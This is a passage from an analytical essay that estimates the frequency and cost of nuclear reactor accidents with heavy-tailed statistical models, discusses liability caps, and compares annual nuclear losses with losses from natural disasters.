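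The calculation does rule out such a low rate for the reactors that had the accidents, but it is much weaker evidence about the EPR, because none of those reactors was an EPR. Raju's learning model assumes that reactors have become at most 50 times safer since the first commercial ones. The EPR's claimed rate is more than 500 times lower than his observed average, so the model almost excludes it whatever the evidence. The manufacturer may well be wrong, since nobody has nearly enough experience to confirm such a low rate. But that only makes the figure untested, which is a weaker conclusion than Raju's.

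### Learning from near misses

Near misses provide more data. A precursor is an incident that could have led to core damage if more had gone wrong, such as a loss of outside power while one of the backup generators is under repair. Analysts enter the failures that occurred into the plant's accident model and calculate the chance that they would have led to core damage. If a fleet has 20 precursors in 1,000 reactor-years, each with a one in 200 chance of core damage, the expected number of damaged cores is 20/200, or 0.1. This gives a rate of one per 10,000 reactor-years, even though no core was damaged.

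The method uses data from dozens or hundreds of incidents instead of a handful of accidents. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues collected about 900 events and judged that 430 of them, at power plants, had some real bearing on core damage. Human error or human decisions played a significant part in more than 165 events. About a quarter of the events relevant to core safety happened while the reactor was starting up, powering down or already cold.

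The precursor method relies only partly on observation, however. It starts with failures that happened, but it estimates the chance of the remaining failures needed for an accident using the same kind of model it is supposed to check. Reporting is also uneven. North America has 29% of the world's reactor experience but 55% of the relevant events, and only the United States has published its precursor calculations. The IAEA's event scale doesn't help much, because a near miss can't score higher than 3, even if it had a one in ten chance of becoming another Chernobyl.

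Precursors can also show what the models leave out. The plants' own safety assessments had missed 30% of the significant precursors in the United States between 2000 and 2010. This shows that the problem of overlooked accidents, which critics raised in 1978, was still there three decades later. The true risk is not necessarily 30% higher, because the missed incidents could have been milder or more dangerous than the rest.

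Sornette and Ayoub (2022), in *Comprehensive Empirical Assessment of Nuclear Power Risks*, combined a large database of precursors with simplified accident models that can be applied to many plants. They attribute 95% of the risk to exogenous factors. They calculate that new designs focused on these factors could reduce Fukushima-scale accidents to about one every 300 years for the worldwide fleet, or about one per 125,000 reactor-years with 415 reactors. This rate is a forecast for reactors that engineers could build, so it shouldn't replace the observed rate in an estimate of what today's reactors cost.

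### How engineers defend their estimates

Engineers who work on probabilistic safety assessment have a good answer to much of this criticism, which is that many assessments were never meant to measure the total risk. Sornette and colleagues, including Wolfgang Kröger, a specialist in the method, explain that assessments usually cover a single reactor in an ideal environment with a sound safety culture. The assessments tend to leave out disasters that affect a large area and the effect of one damaged reactor on its neighbours. Bizet and Lévêque add that analysts assume everyone follows the rules and a competent regulator enforces them.

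An assessment of this kind does rather well on the accidents it covers, which are those that begin with a fault inside a single water-cooled reactor. An estimate of one in 20,000 implies about 0.8 severe accidents of this type, and the narrow list contains one, Three Mile Island. Fukushima is outside the assessment's scope because it involved a tsunami and three reactors in trouble at once, and Chernobyl is outside it because it was another type of reactor.

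If the number leaves out tsunamis, neighbouring reactors and weak regulators, it is not the frequency of accidents, and nobody should multiply it by the cost of an accident to get expected damage. The 1975 study did this. Its defenders also cannot say that it ignored outside hazards, because Rasmussen's team reported that it had analysed earthquakes, floods and tornadoes, and thought it very unlikely that it had overlooked anything that would change the total significantly.

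Some newer assessments, such as Areva's for the EPR, include external hazards. The manufacturer Westinghouse considered floods, extreme winds and earthquakes for its AP1000 reactor and concluded that they added little to the risk from internal faults. This contrasts sharply with the 95% that Sornette and Ayoub attribute to exogenous factors, although they mostly studied older plants and may define the category differently. A new design could be much better protected. The assessment may also understate external hazards, because it is harder to estimate how often the sea rises 14 metres than how often a pump fails.

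*Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?* (2021) identifies another assumption, that the events that start an accident occur independently of the condition of the plant's safety systems. A badly maintained plant may have both more breakdowns and less reliable backups, in which case multiplying the two probabilities underestimates the chance of an accident. Raju cites a 1966 example in which General Electric calculated a one in a million chance of catastrophe by assuming that three systems would fail independently, each once in a hundred years.

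Old accidents are still relevant to future risk because most of the plants are still the same ones. The defence is right that each accident led to real improvements, and the fall in smaller accidents is evidence that they worked. But in the IAEA's *Age Distribution*, about half of operating reactors are at least 40 years old, which means they started up in the year of Chernobyl or earlier. Only about a fifth have started since Fukushima. The older plants have had new equipment and procedures, but their sites and basic designs haven't changed.

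Owners also have to act on what they learn. According to Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, evidence emerged in the 1980s, well after construction of the Fukushima plant began, that waves higher than ten metres had struck the area. Neither the owner nor the Japanese regulator acted on it. Chernobyl had led to safety improvements around the world, but they did not include raising Fukushima's sea wall.

If the defenders are right that reactors have improved, the years since Chernobyl are the best guide. They include one severe accident in about 17,000 reactor-years, a rate of 0.6 per 10,000 reactor-years, with a 90% interval from 0.03 to 2.8. That range includes both the 1975 estimate of 0.5 and the long-run average of 1.5. Starting the count after Fukushima leaves about 6,500 reactor-years with no severe accident, so by the rule of three the rate is probably below 4.6 per 10,000. But even if the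 rate were still 1.5, there would be a 38% chance of no severe accident in that many reactor-years.

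## What is an average worth when one accident dominates the total?

In the 2015 version of the accident database, Fukushima accounts for nearly 60% of all the damage, so the average cost of an accident depends mostly on whether the record includes it. Researchers have tried to get around this by fitting curves to the whole range of losses, but the curves they chose have an infinite average. An analyst can make the average finite by assuming a largest possible loss, but the result then depends on that assumption. If one accident a year costs at least $20 million, raising the assumed maximum from $166 billion to $16.6 trillion increases the expected loss from $1.4 billion to $11 billion a year (in 2013 dollars). The record is too short to show that the average is infinite. Losses from some natural disasters have tails that are just as heavy.

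### How an average can be infinite

The curve in question is the Pareto distribution. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, define it by the chance that a loss X is larger than some amount x:

P(X > x) = (u/x)^α, for x of at least u

Here u is the smallest loss the analyst counts, and α is the tail exponent. If α is 2, a loss ten times as large is 100 times rarer. If α is 1, it is ten times rarer, and if α is 0.55, it is only 3.5 times rarer. With α = 0.55 and u = $20 million, half of the accidents counted cost less than about $70 million, one in nine costs more than $1.1 billion, and one in 143 costs more than $166 billion, the database's figure for Fukushima.

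The average is finite only if α is greater than 1, when it equals αu/(α − 1). Dividing the losses into bands that each span a factor of ten shows why. With α = 0.55, accidents of $20 million to $200 million add $44 million to the average cost of an accident. The next three bands, which reach $200 billion, add $125 million, $353 million and nearly $1 billion. Each band adds 2.8 times as much as the one below it, because the losses grow tenfold while their probability falls by much less. If there is no largest loss, the total is infinite. It is still infinite at α = 1, where every band adds the same amount. When α is above 1, each band adds less than the one below it by a constant factor, so the total is finite.

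Chen and Wang illustrate the problem with the St Petersburg paradox, an eighteenth-century puzzle. A casino tosses a coin until it lands tails, and pays $2 if that takes one toss, $4 if it takes two, $8 if it takes three, and so on. Each possible outcome adds $1 to the expected payout, so the expected payout is infinite, yet few people would pay more than $20 to play. One explanation is that no casino could pay the largest prizes. If the casino has about $1 billion, the expected payout is $31, and with $1 trillion it is still only $41. The payouts roughly follow a Pareto distribution with α = 1, where a cap on payouts makes the average finite and the exact size of the cap matters little. At α = 0.55, however, a cap 1,000 times higher makes the average about 22 times larger.

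The average of an actual record is always finite. But when α is below 1, it tends to rise as the record gets longer, because a longer record is more likely to include an enormous loss. With α = 0.55, a record with ten times as many accidents would typically have an average about 6.6 times as high. So unlike with a thin-tailed hazard, more data doesn't bring the analyst closer to a true figure.

### Three fits to the accident record

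The standard estimate of α from n losses above the threshold u is

α = n / [ln(x₁/u) + ln(x₂/u) + … + ln(xₙ/u)]

Because the formula uses logarithms, a change in the largest loss affects α much less than it affects the average. This is useful for nuclear accidents, whose recorded costs have changed so much.

Sornette and colleagues fitted the curve to 99 events and found α to be about 0.7, give or take 0.1. They compared their curve with the exceedance curve from the 1975 *Reactor Safety Study*, which drops steeply beyond $1 billion, and concluded that losses above $1 billion had been about 100 times more frequent than predicted. Part of that difference arises because the database counts the cost of ruined plants and includes other kinds of nuclear facility, both of which the 1975 curve leaves out. Sornette and colleagues also warn that the database isn't reliable enough to base policy on.

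They also suggest why engineers might underestimate the largest losses. In their simple model, an accident develops in stages, each with a probability β of leading to another, and each new stage does Λ times as much damage as the last. If Λ is greater than 1, the losses have a Pareto tail with an exponent of |ln β|/ln Λ. The 1975 curve corresponds to β = 0.90 and Λ = 1.05, which gives an exponent of 2.2. The recorded losses correspond to β = 0.95 and Λ = 1.10, which gives 0.54. Raising both numbers by about 5% turns a finite average into an infinite one. This is weak evidence about how real accidents develop, since a model with two adjustable numbers can fit many curves. But it shows how a small error in the chance of an accident getting worse could produce a very large error in expected damage.

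Hofert and Wüthrich estimated frequency and size separately, as insurers do. They counted 61 losses above $20 million (in 2010 dollars) and put the recent frequency at 0.29% per reactor-year, or about 1.3 a year for the 443 reactors operating in 2012. Their estimates of α ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, depending on the method and on how many losses they included. Pareto losses should form a single straight line on a logarithmic chart, but these bent at around $150 million. They therefore fitted the Pareto tail in their final model only to the 19 losses above the bend, with α = 0.78.

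Their forecast is easy to reproduce. About 34% of the losses are above $150 million, or 0.44 such losses a year. The share of those that exceed $20 billion is (150/20,000)^0.78, or 2.2%. Multiplying the two gives about a 1% chance per year of a loss above $20 billion. For a single average plant, they put the chance of a loss above $10 billion at about 3 in 100,000 per year. An engineering assessment they cite put it at about one in 10 million for the Swiss plant at Mühleberg. Mühleberg may well have been safer than the average plant, but that seems unlikely to explain a 300-fold difference.

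Hofert and Wüthrich recorded Fukushima as a $28 billion loss. With the later figure of $166 billion, their estimate of the exponent for the 19 largest losses would fall from 0.79 to about 0.74, so a sixfold increase in the largest loss changes the exponent very little.

With a longer list, Wheatley and colleagues found that losses before and after 1980 followed different distributions. The 44 earlier losses above $20 million had a median of $283 million and a fairly thin tail. The 59 later ones had a median of only $77 million but a much heavier tail, with α at about 0.55. The estimate of α hardly changed when they raised the threshold from $20 million to $1 billion, which is what you would expect with a true Pareto tail.

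Wheatley and colleagues link the change to the safety measures that followed Three Mile Island. They suggest that better control of complex systems suppresses moderate accidents and sometimes makes extreme ones worse. They acknowledge that better reporting of small events would also lower the median. A third possibility is that the mix of sites on the list changed. Eight of its 15 costliest events happened before 1980 at sites other than power plants, including the Rocky Flats weapons factory in Colorado and the Sellafield site in England. Sornette and colleagues, using the shorter list, had found no significant change in the tail over time. The fit to the later losses is still the more relevant of the two fits for today's reactors, because it leaves out the early weapons sites.

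### Are the largest accidents a class of their own?

Even a Pareto tail with α = 0.55 might understate the largest accidents. Sornette uses the term "dragon-king" for an extreme event that doesn't belong to the same distribution as the smaller ones, usually because some process amplifies it once it passes a certain point, as when a fire reaches a fuel store. If dragon-kings exist, an analyst can't predict their size or frequency by extending a curve fitted to smaller accidents.

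The evidence is clearest for radiation. Wheatley and colleagues scored releases on a scale where each step means ten times as much radioactivity. Most scored below about 5 and followed a Pareto curve. The other four, from Chernobyl, Three Mile Island, Fukushima and a 1957 explosion at a Soviet plutonium plant near Kyshtym, scored between 7 and 8. A model that treated the largest releases as a separate group fitted significantly better than one that did not (p = 0.04), although the analysis included only 15 releases.

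But the scale measures the amount of radioactivity, which is a poor guide to damage. Three Mile Island scores 7.9, higher than Fukushima's 7.5, although it cost very little outside the plant. The four accidents therefore don't form a natural group for studying cost.

In financial losses, the three apparent dragon-kings are Fukushima, Chernobyl and the 1995 sodium leak at Monju, which released no radioactivity. The test gave p-values of about 0.1, too high to reject an ordinary Pareto tail at the usual 5% threshold. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) concludes more firmly, from radiation and damage together, that the largest nuclear accidents are dragon-kings, but notes that the tests lose power when they include the 20 largest events. It also notes that a pure Pareto curve with α = 0.4 would produce a largest loss of 60% of the total. A very heavy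 tail and a separate class of disasters are hard to tell apart with so few accidents.

The choice affects forecasts. In their dragon-king model, Wheatley and colleagues used α = 0.55 for losses up to $1.1 billion and α = 0.4, a value based on five losses, above that.

| Model | Loss with a 1% chance of being exceeded in a year | Return period of a Fukushima-sized year |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Pareto | $54 billion to $116 billion | about 120 to 185 years |
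| With dragon-kings | $121 billion to $332 billion | about 75 to 115 years |

The ranges reflect different assumptions about how often accidents above $20 million happen. The preprint led with the most pessimistic case, a 50% chance of another loss as large as Fukushima within 50 years. Wheatley and colleagues widened this to between 60 and 150 years in the published article of 2017. *Statistically assessing of the risks of commercial nuclear energy* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2016), a summary for a general audience, puts the standard error of such estimates at about 50%. Even that may be too small, because it doesn't seem to cover the possibility that the curve has the wrong shape.

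### Putting a ceiling on the loss

Nobody can lose an infinite amount of money, so any real distribution of losses must have an upper limit. Chen and Wang accept this, but argue that an infinite-mean model may still fit the data better, and that imposing a bound can give varying or even misleading results. In *Understanding the Improbable*, a survey of heavy tails in environmental economics, Conte and Kelly (2021) say that an infinite estimate means only that the data contain few or no observations near the limit.

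If no loss can exceed a ceiling c, the average loss per accident is

α/(1 − α) × [c^(1−α) − u^(1−α)] / [u^(−α) − c^(−α)]

When the ceiling c is high, the average grows roughly in proportion to c^(1−α). With α = 0.55, a ceiling ten times higher makes the average about 2.8 times larger. Wheatley and colleagues tried ceilings of one, ten and 100 times the cost of Fukushima. The table shows the results in billions of dollars a year, assuming one accident a year above $20 million. It also shows the same calculation using Hofert and Wüthrich's curve and frequency.

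| Loss ceiling | Plain Pareto, α = 0.55 | With dragon-kings | Hofert and Wüthrich's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| $166 billion | 1.4 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| $1.66 trillion | 4.0 | 5.4 | 1.6 |
| $16.6 trillion | 11 | 20 | 2.8 |

The preprint's text gives $1.5 billion and $5.5 billion for the first two ceilings. These figures belong to the dragon-king model, but the preprint's table lists them under the plain Pareto. The two row labels appear to be swapped. Putting α = 0.55 into the formula gives exactly the row labelled dragon-king, and the other row matches a model in which five of the 59 losses since 1980 are in the dragon-king range. The mistake barely changes the result at the lowest ceiling but nearly doubles it at the highest.

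Small changes in α also matter more as the ceiling rises. In the published article, α is 0.5 to 0.6. With a ceiling of $166 billion, that range gives an expected loss of $1.1 billion to $1.8 billion a year. With a ceiling of $16.6 trillion, it gives $7 billion to $18 billion a year.

The formula also assumes that accidents above the ceiling never happen, and it spreads their probability over the smaller ones. An analyst might instead assume that those accidents still happen but cost no more than the ceiling, as they would if there were no more property to destroy. For the plain Pareto, this assumption gives $2.6 billion, $7.2 billion and $20 billion a year, nearly twice as much as the formula gives.

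The lowest ceiling looks too low compared with the record. The four largest losses since 1980 in the preprint's list total $216 billion, or $6.2 billion a year over 35 years, more than four times the modelled $1.4 billion. One reason is that the list has 1.7 accidents a year in this period, while the model assumes one. The main reason is that a loss of nearly Fukushima's size is extremely unlikely in a model with its ceiling at Fukushima, although one has already happened. Without Fukushima, the same list gives $1.4 billion a year, so it closely matches the model only if the accident that set the ceiling is left out. Revising Chernobyl's loss to $259 billion also makes it larger than Fukushima's, and using that figure as the ceiling raises the modelled average to $1.7 billion a year.

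The higher ceilings are harder to justify. Wheatley and colleagues argue that making New York or Zurich uninhabitable could cost tens of trillions of dollars, since both are fairly close to a nuclear plant. A loss of $16.6 trillion would have been about the size of the American economy in 2013. It would require the permanent loss of a huge city, and people would probably accept some extra radiation or spend heavily on cleaning up before abandoning that much property. A ceiling of $1 trillion or $2 trillion seems more plausible, but that is a judgement that can't be settled from the data. In the plain Pareto model, accidents costlier than Fukushima, which have never happened, account for about 65% of the expected loss with a ceiling of $1.66 trillion and 88% with a ceiling of $16.6 trillion.

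### Does the record rule out a finite average?

Hofert and Wüthrich conclude that the average is infinite, but their estimate for the largest losses doesn't exclude a finite one. For the 19 largest, α is 0.79 with a standard error of 0.19. The usual 95% interval runs from about 0.4 to 1.2, which includes values above 1, where the average is finite. Using all 61 losses gives 0.56 with a standard error of 0.07, which would put the whole interval below 1 if one Pareto curve described every loss from a $20 million repair to Chernobyl. The bend at $150 million suggests that one curve doesn't fit them all.

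Wheatley and colleagues got a similar result when they fitted the whole period from 1946 to 2014. Their best fit joined two Pareto curves at $800 million. Above that point, α was 0.87 with a standard error of 0.16, which is also compatible with a finite average. They have good reason to prefer the later period, since losses before and after 1980 look different, but the fit for that period depends on fewer large accidents.

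The estimate of α also depends on the threshold. *A Pareto tail plot without moment restrictions* (Klar, 2023) analyzed 216 nuclear events with a method that works whether or not the average is finite. The 64 largest losses gave α = 0.49, the 31 largest gave 0.76, and the 13 largest gave 0.57. The estimates did not stabilize, but all were well below 1, and Klar considered an infinite average very likely.

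Klar's analysis of the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta, Canada, is a reason for caution. The 571 largest costs gave α = 0.85, which other researchers had read as an infinite average. When Klar kept only the 142 largest, α rose to 1.17, which implies a finite average, and it stayed there for the 50 largest. Alberta had enough very large costs to show that the tail falls off faster far out. The nuclear record has only about a dozen losses in the corresponding part of the tail, so a similar change could easily go unnoticed.

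The losses might also fit a lognormal curve, which means that their logarithms follow a bell curve. On a logarithmic chart, a lognormal tail can look almost as straight as a Pareto tail over a wide range, but it gradually steepens, and its average is always finite. For the full period, Wheatley and colleagues found that a lognormal fitted clearly better than a single Pareto curve and about as well as two Pareto curves joined together. The fitted lognormal implies an average of about $2.4 billion per accident above $20 million, with no ceiling placed on losses.

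That figure is finite, but it is nearly as uncertain as the average that depended on the choice of ceiling. The lognormal's parameter σ measures how widely the losses are spread, and the researchers estimated it at 2.85 with a standard error of 0.5. Raising σ by one standard error, with the other parameter unchanged, increases the average to about $11 billion.

### The tails of natural disasters

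Hurricane losses have a heavy tail, though a thinner one than nuclear losses. Willoughby and Hernandez (2014), in *Statistics of Hurricane Damage in the US*, fitted a Pareto curve to the normalised damage from the 33 most destructive storms since 1900 and found α = 1.14, compared with 1.37 for whole seasons. Conte and Kelly (2016), in *An Imperfect Storm*, also found a finite average for American hurricane damage, but an infinite variance, so an average over many years converges unusually slowly. With α = 1.14, a record 100 times as long would reduce the typical error in the average by only about 43%, compared with 90% for a thin-tailed hazard.

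The hurricane exponent of 1.14 is also uncertain. Its standard error is roughly 0.20 (α divided by the square root of the number of storms), so the true α could be below 1, which would make the hurricane average infinite too. The difference between 1.14 for hurricanes and 0.79 for the 19 largest nuclear losses is only about 1.3 standard errors, so it could be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation if the nuclear exponent is 0.55, as Wheatley and colleagues found for the years since 1980.

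Willoughby and Hernandez doubt that hurricane losses follow a Pareto curve, because the tail of a lognormal can look like one. They say extending the Pareto to very rare storms may then produce losses that exist only in the approximation. *Quantile and Log-Quantile Least Squares for Robust-Efficient Fitting and Validation* (2026) tests this by fitting five curves to 32 twentieth-century hurricanes and using them to predict the storms of 2000 to 2022. All five passed a standard test of fit, though one has an infinite average and the other four have finite ones. Their predictions differed widely. The chance that a damaging storm would cost more than $200 billion in 2022 dollars was 2.7% under the lognormal and 11% under the curve with an infinite average. The actual share was 4.5%, but that was a single storm, Katrina, so even for hurricanes a century of data can't identify the right curve.

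Hurricanes have clear physical limits, but their losses still have a heavy tail. Conte and Kelly note in their survey that Hurricane Patricia broke the record for low central pressure, a measure of intensity, by only about 1%. Damage records can be broken by much wider margins, because damage also depends on what the storm hits. Willoughby and Hernandez trace the heavy tail to the sizes of towns, which roughly follow a Pareto distribution with α = 1. To imitate storms that hit several towns at once, they added up the sizes of towns in randomly chosen groups of four to eight. The totals had exponents of 1.1 to 1.4, close to those for real hurricane losses. A reactor accident upwind of a large city would be costly for the same reason.

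Several other natural hazards have exponents in the nuclear range.

| Losses | Tail exponent α | Source |
|---|---|---|
| American hurricane seasons | 1.37 | Willoughby and Hernandez |
| American hurricanes, 33 largest | 1.14 | Willoughby and Hernandez |
| Earthquakes | 0.6 to 1.5 | Chen and Wang |
| Some wind catastrophes | about 0.7 | Chen and Wang |
| American tornadoes, 1970–2011 | about 0.5 | *Large Variance and Fat Tail of Damage by Natural Disaster* |

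Chen and Wang take the earthquake range from earlier work based on seismic theory, not from a direct fit to a list of losses. The tornado figure comes from *Large Variance and Fat Tail of Damage by Natural Disaster* (2014), which assumes that the damage follows a power law. The figure is as low as any of the main nuclear estimates, yet insurers are able to price tornado cover every year because tornadoes are frequent and the largest possible loss from one is small compared with an insurer's reserves. An exponent below 1 is therefore less alarming if the largest possible loss is small and the record includes losses close to it. Nobody knows the largest possible loss from a nuclear accident, and the limit for great earthquakes is probably not much better known.

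### Who pays above the limit

Hofert and Wüthrich conclude that no finite premium could pay for unlimited insurance against nuclear accidents. Insurers therefore set a maximum payout. Wheatley and colleagues point out that this limits the insurer's loss and leaves the government and the public to bear any damage beyond that limit.

In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits the nuclear industry's liability for an accident. Since 2024, the owner of a large plant has had to buy $500 million of liability insurance for each site. If the damage outside the plant exceeds that, the owners of all the country's large reactors share the excess cost, up to about $166 million per reactor. Together, the insurance and the owners' payments come to roughly $16 billion, about a tenth of the Japanese government's estimate for Fukushima. The industry owes nothing beyond that, and Congress would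 have to decide whether and how to compensate the remaining victims. In 2024, Congress extended the system to the end of 2065.

Japan has no such limit. Under its 1961 compensation law, a plant's owner is liable for all the damage, whether or not it was at fault, but has to arrange only ¥120 billion of insurance or other security per site. That is about 0.5% of the official estimate for Fukushima. The law exempts owners from liability for damage caused by an exceptionally grave natural disaster, but the government declined to apply the exemption to the 2011 tsunami. In practice, liability is still limited by what the company can pay. TEPCO could not have paid the bill itself, so the state lent it the money.

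The Pareto model gives a rough idea of how a limit on the industry's liability divides the expected loss between the industry and the public. If a $16 billion limit applied to every accident in the world and covered all kinds of damage, and losses followed the plain Pareto curve with one accident a year, the industry and its insurers would pay an average of about $0.9 billion a year, whatever the largest possible accident might cost. The public's share would average $1.7 billion a year if losses stopped at $166 billion, $6.4 billion if they stopped at $1.66 trillion, and nearly $20 billion if they stopped at $16.6 trillion. Insurers can therefore set a premium without knowing how bad the worst accident could be, but a government that wants to budget for the public's share has to guess how large that accident might be.

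## Which costs more per year, and how sure is the answer?

In an average year, natural disasters cost the world about $267 billion and nuclear accidents about $14 billion. Natural disasters cost far more even if the highest published estimates for Chernobyl and Fukushima are right. The worst single events are much closer in cost, and which one ranks first depends mostly on how much Chernobyl cost.

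Amounts are in 2025 dollars unless another year is given. US consumer prices rose about 38% between 2013 and 2025, so the accident database's figure for Fukushima, $166 billion in 2013 dollars, becomes about $230 billion.

### Adding up the recorded losses

Hakner reports that Chernobyl and Fukushima together cost about five times as much as all the other accidents in the database combined. The nuclear total therefore depends mostly on what those two cost.

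| Total cost ($ billion) | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl | 44 | 358 | 940 |
| Fukushima | 174 | 230 | 475 |
| All other accidents | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| Total | about 330 | about 700 | about 1,525 |

The middle column uses costs from the 2016 database. The low column uses the database's earlier figure for Chernobyl and the Japanese government's latest total for Fukushima. The high column uses the Japan Center for Economic Research's figure of ¥41 trillion for Fukushima, converted at the 2019 exchange rate.

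The high figure for Chernobyl comes from a weak source, *Chernobyl Accident* (2018), a blog post that quotes a research report. The report counted about ten million people as exposed, roughly a third each in Russia, Ukraine and Belarus, and tripled one country's 30-year estimate to get about $700 billion. This assumes Russia lost as much as each of the other two. But Yabloko, a Russian political party, separately calculated a loss of at least $500 billion from the three governments' figures, so $700 billion is high but not absurd. The table lists the $700 billion as 2016 dollars.

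IAEA's *Nuclear Power Reactors in the World* (2025) counts 20,163 reactor-years over the 70 years of nuclear power up to the end of 2024. Dividing the middle total by 70 gives $10 billion a year, which is too low for today because the world averaged only 288 reactors over those years and had 417 at the end of 2024. Dividing by reactor-years instead gives about $35 million per reactor-year, or $14 billion a year for 417 reactors. This adjustment is roughly equivalent to normalising the losses from old hurricanes.

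| Average loss per year ($ billion) | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| **World** | | | |
| Nuclear accidents, total divided by 70 years | 5 | 10 | 22 |
| Nuclear accidents, adjusted to 417 reactors | 7 | 14 | 32 |
| Nuclear accidents, modelled | 2 | 7 | 28 |
| Tropical cyclones | 90 | – | 105 |
| All natural disasters | 220 | 267 | 450 |
| **United States** | | | |
| Nuclear accidents, American record | 0.3 | – | 1.1 |
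| Nuclear accidents, world loss rate for 94 reactors | 1.5 | 3.3 | 7 |
| Hurricanes | 22 | 35 | 67 |

For all natural disasters, the low figure is Swiss Re Institute's total for 2025, the year with the lowest losses since 2019. The middle figure is Swiss Re's ten-year average, and the high figure is Verisk's modelled average. The three hurricane figures come from normalised storm losses since 1900, the billion-dollar disaster list and the Congressional Budget Office's simulations.

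The cyclone figures are rough. From 2015 to 2024, tropical cyclones caused between a third and two-fifths of the world's insured losses from natural disasters, and the table's figures are based on the assumption that they caused the same share of economic losses. Those ten years included several very expensive hurricanes, so an average over a longer period would probably be lower.

Nuclear accidents have cost the United States relatively little. Three of the 15 most expensive accidents in the database happened at American plants: Three Mile Island ($11 billion), one near Athens, Alabama, in 1985 ($2.1 billion), and one in Plymouth, Massachusetts, in 1986 ($1.2 billion), all in 2013 dollars. The 201 events outside the top 15 cost at most about $40 billion in total. Even if all of them had been American, the country's nuclear losses would average only about $1.1 billion a year.

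But the United States has had no accident with a large release, and its 4,973 reactor-years are too few to show that it never will. Applying the world's average loss per reactor-year to the 94 American reactors gives $3.3 billion a year, about a tenth of the middle figure for hurricanes. This estimate is probably too high, because the world average includes the loss from Chernobyl, which had a type of reactor that no American utility runs.

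The 1975 *Reactor Safety Study* estimated that hurricanes cause 250 times as much damage per year as accidents at 100 reactors. The ratio is now about 11 using the worldwide loss rate, or between 30 and 125 using only the American record. The study's ratio is higher partly because it left out the cost of the ruined plant. The study was right that hurricanes cost more, but the gap was probably much smaller than it claimed.

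### Do the modelled averages change the ranking?

The modelled nuclear row uses the dragon-king curve of Wheatley and colleagues, with losses capped at 1, 10 and 100 times the cost of Fukushima. Even the highest of the resulting averages, $28 billion, is about a tenth of the natural disaster average. The plain Pareto curve gives lower averages.

Under the two lower ceilings, the models give a smaller average than the record. One reason is that the database contains two accidents in 70 years at least as costly as Fukushima, while the plain curve predicts one in about 140 years, given one accident a year above the $20 million threshold. The researchers fitted that curve when they still put Chernobyl's cost at $32 billion. The modelled averages are therefore not a safe upper limit.

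### How costly would the worst accident have to be?

Since a higher ceiling always raises the modelled average, some ceiling must make nuclear accidents as costly as natural disasters. When the ceiling c is very high, the earlier formula for the average loss per accident simplifies to roughly

α/(1 − α) × u^α × c^(1−α)

where u is now about $27.6 million ($20 million in 2013 dollars). At one accident a year, this average is also the expected annual loss. Setting it equal to $267 billion and solving for c gives

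c = [$267 billion × (1 − α) / (α × u^α)]^(1/(1−α))

With α = 0.55, the break-even ceiling is about $13,000 trillion. UBS's *Global Wealth Report 2026* (2026) puts personal wealth in 56 countries and territories at about $518 trillion at the end of 2025. These places hold more than 92% of the world's personal wealth, so the world total is at most about $563 trillion. To break even, a single accident would have to be able to destroy about 23 times that amount. Personal wealth leaves out public property such as roads and schools, but adding it would still leave the total far below the ceiling.

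The exponent 1/(1−α) makes the answer extremely sensitive to α. *A Pareto tail plot without moment restrictions* found values as low as 0.40 and suggested about 0.65 as a possible value for the tail. The next table gives the break-even ceiling for several values of α, assuming one accident a year.

| Tail of the loss curve | Accidents above the ceiling never happen | Accidents above the ceiling cost the ceiling |
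|---|---|---|
| α = 0.65 | $1.1 quintillion | $330 quadrillion |
| α = 0.55 | $13 quadrillion | $3.4 quadrillion |
| α = 0.55, then 0.4 for the largest | $640 trillion to $1,000 trillion | $140 trillion to $220 trillion |
| α = 0.40 throughout | $240 trillion | $52 trillion |

The third row has ranges because the result depends on how many accidents reach the heavier part of the tail. The lower ends assume 11%, as the plain curve implies, and the upper ends assume 8.5%, the share since 1980. The first range is about $460 trillion to $720 trillion in 2013 dollars. After adjusting for inflation, its lower end is at least as large as the world's wealth.

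Where the break-even ceiling is several quadrillion dollars, nuclear accidents can't match natural disasters in yearly cost, however bad the worst accident might be. But the lowest ceiling, $52 trillion, is not far above the tens of trillions that Wheatley and colleagues suggested for the loss of New York. In their 2016 paper, they also allow for up to 1.4 accidents a year instead of one, which would lower that ceiling to about $30 trillion.

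The calculated annual costs of the two hazards can be equal, but only with the heaviest tail, the highest accident frequency and a ceiling more than 100 times the cost of Fukushima. With a more plausible ceiling of $2 trillion per accident, the same tail gives about $40 billion a year at one accident a year, or $55 billion at 1.4. Using Verisk's figure of $450 billion for natural disasters would more than double every ceiling in the table.

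We can also compare annual costs without a Pareto curve. At the observed rate of one large release every 24 years, nuclear accidents would cost as much per year as natural disasters only if large releases cost an average of $6.4 trillion each. The middle estimates for Chernobyl and Fukushima average about $0.3 trillion.

### Losses per unit of exposure

The world loses far less to nuclear accidents than to natural disasters partly because it has few reactors. They supplied 9% of the world's electricity in 2025, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Global highlights for 2025* (2026). If they had supplied all of it, with the same loss per unit of electricity, nuclear accidents would cost about $160 billion a year using the middle estimates and $350 billion using the high ones, which is well above the average for natural disasters.

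A less extreme case is the target of tripling nuclear capacity by 2050. If the average reactor size and the loss per reactor stayed the same, nuclear losses would be about $43 billion a year, more than the $35 billion for American hurricanes. Newer reactors would probably be safer, so this estimate is more likely too high than too low.

Calculating the loss per megawatt-hour requires the total electricity that reactors have ever produced. The World Nuclear Association estimates that reactors have avoided 43.6 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide since 1970 compared with gas, and now avoid 1.25 billion tonnes a year. The total is about 35 times the current annual figure. Multiplying 2025's output of 2,702 terawatt-hours by that ratio gives roughly 94,000 terawatt-hours since 1970. The annual figures in the IAEA's *Trend in Electricity Supplied* add up to about 50,800 terawatt-hours for 2005 to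 2024, which leaves an average of about 1,200 a year for 1970 to 2004. That is plausible, if perhaps a little low, for an industry whose annual output grew from almost nothing to about 2,600 terawatt-hours.

| Nuclear accident losses | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per reactor-year | $16 million | $35 million | $76 million |
| Per megawatt-hour | $3.50 | $7.40 | $16 |

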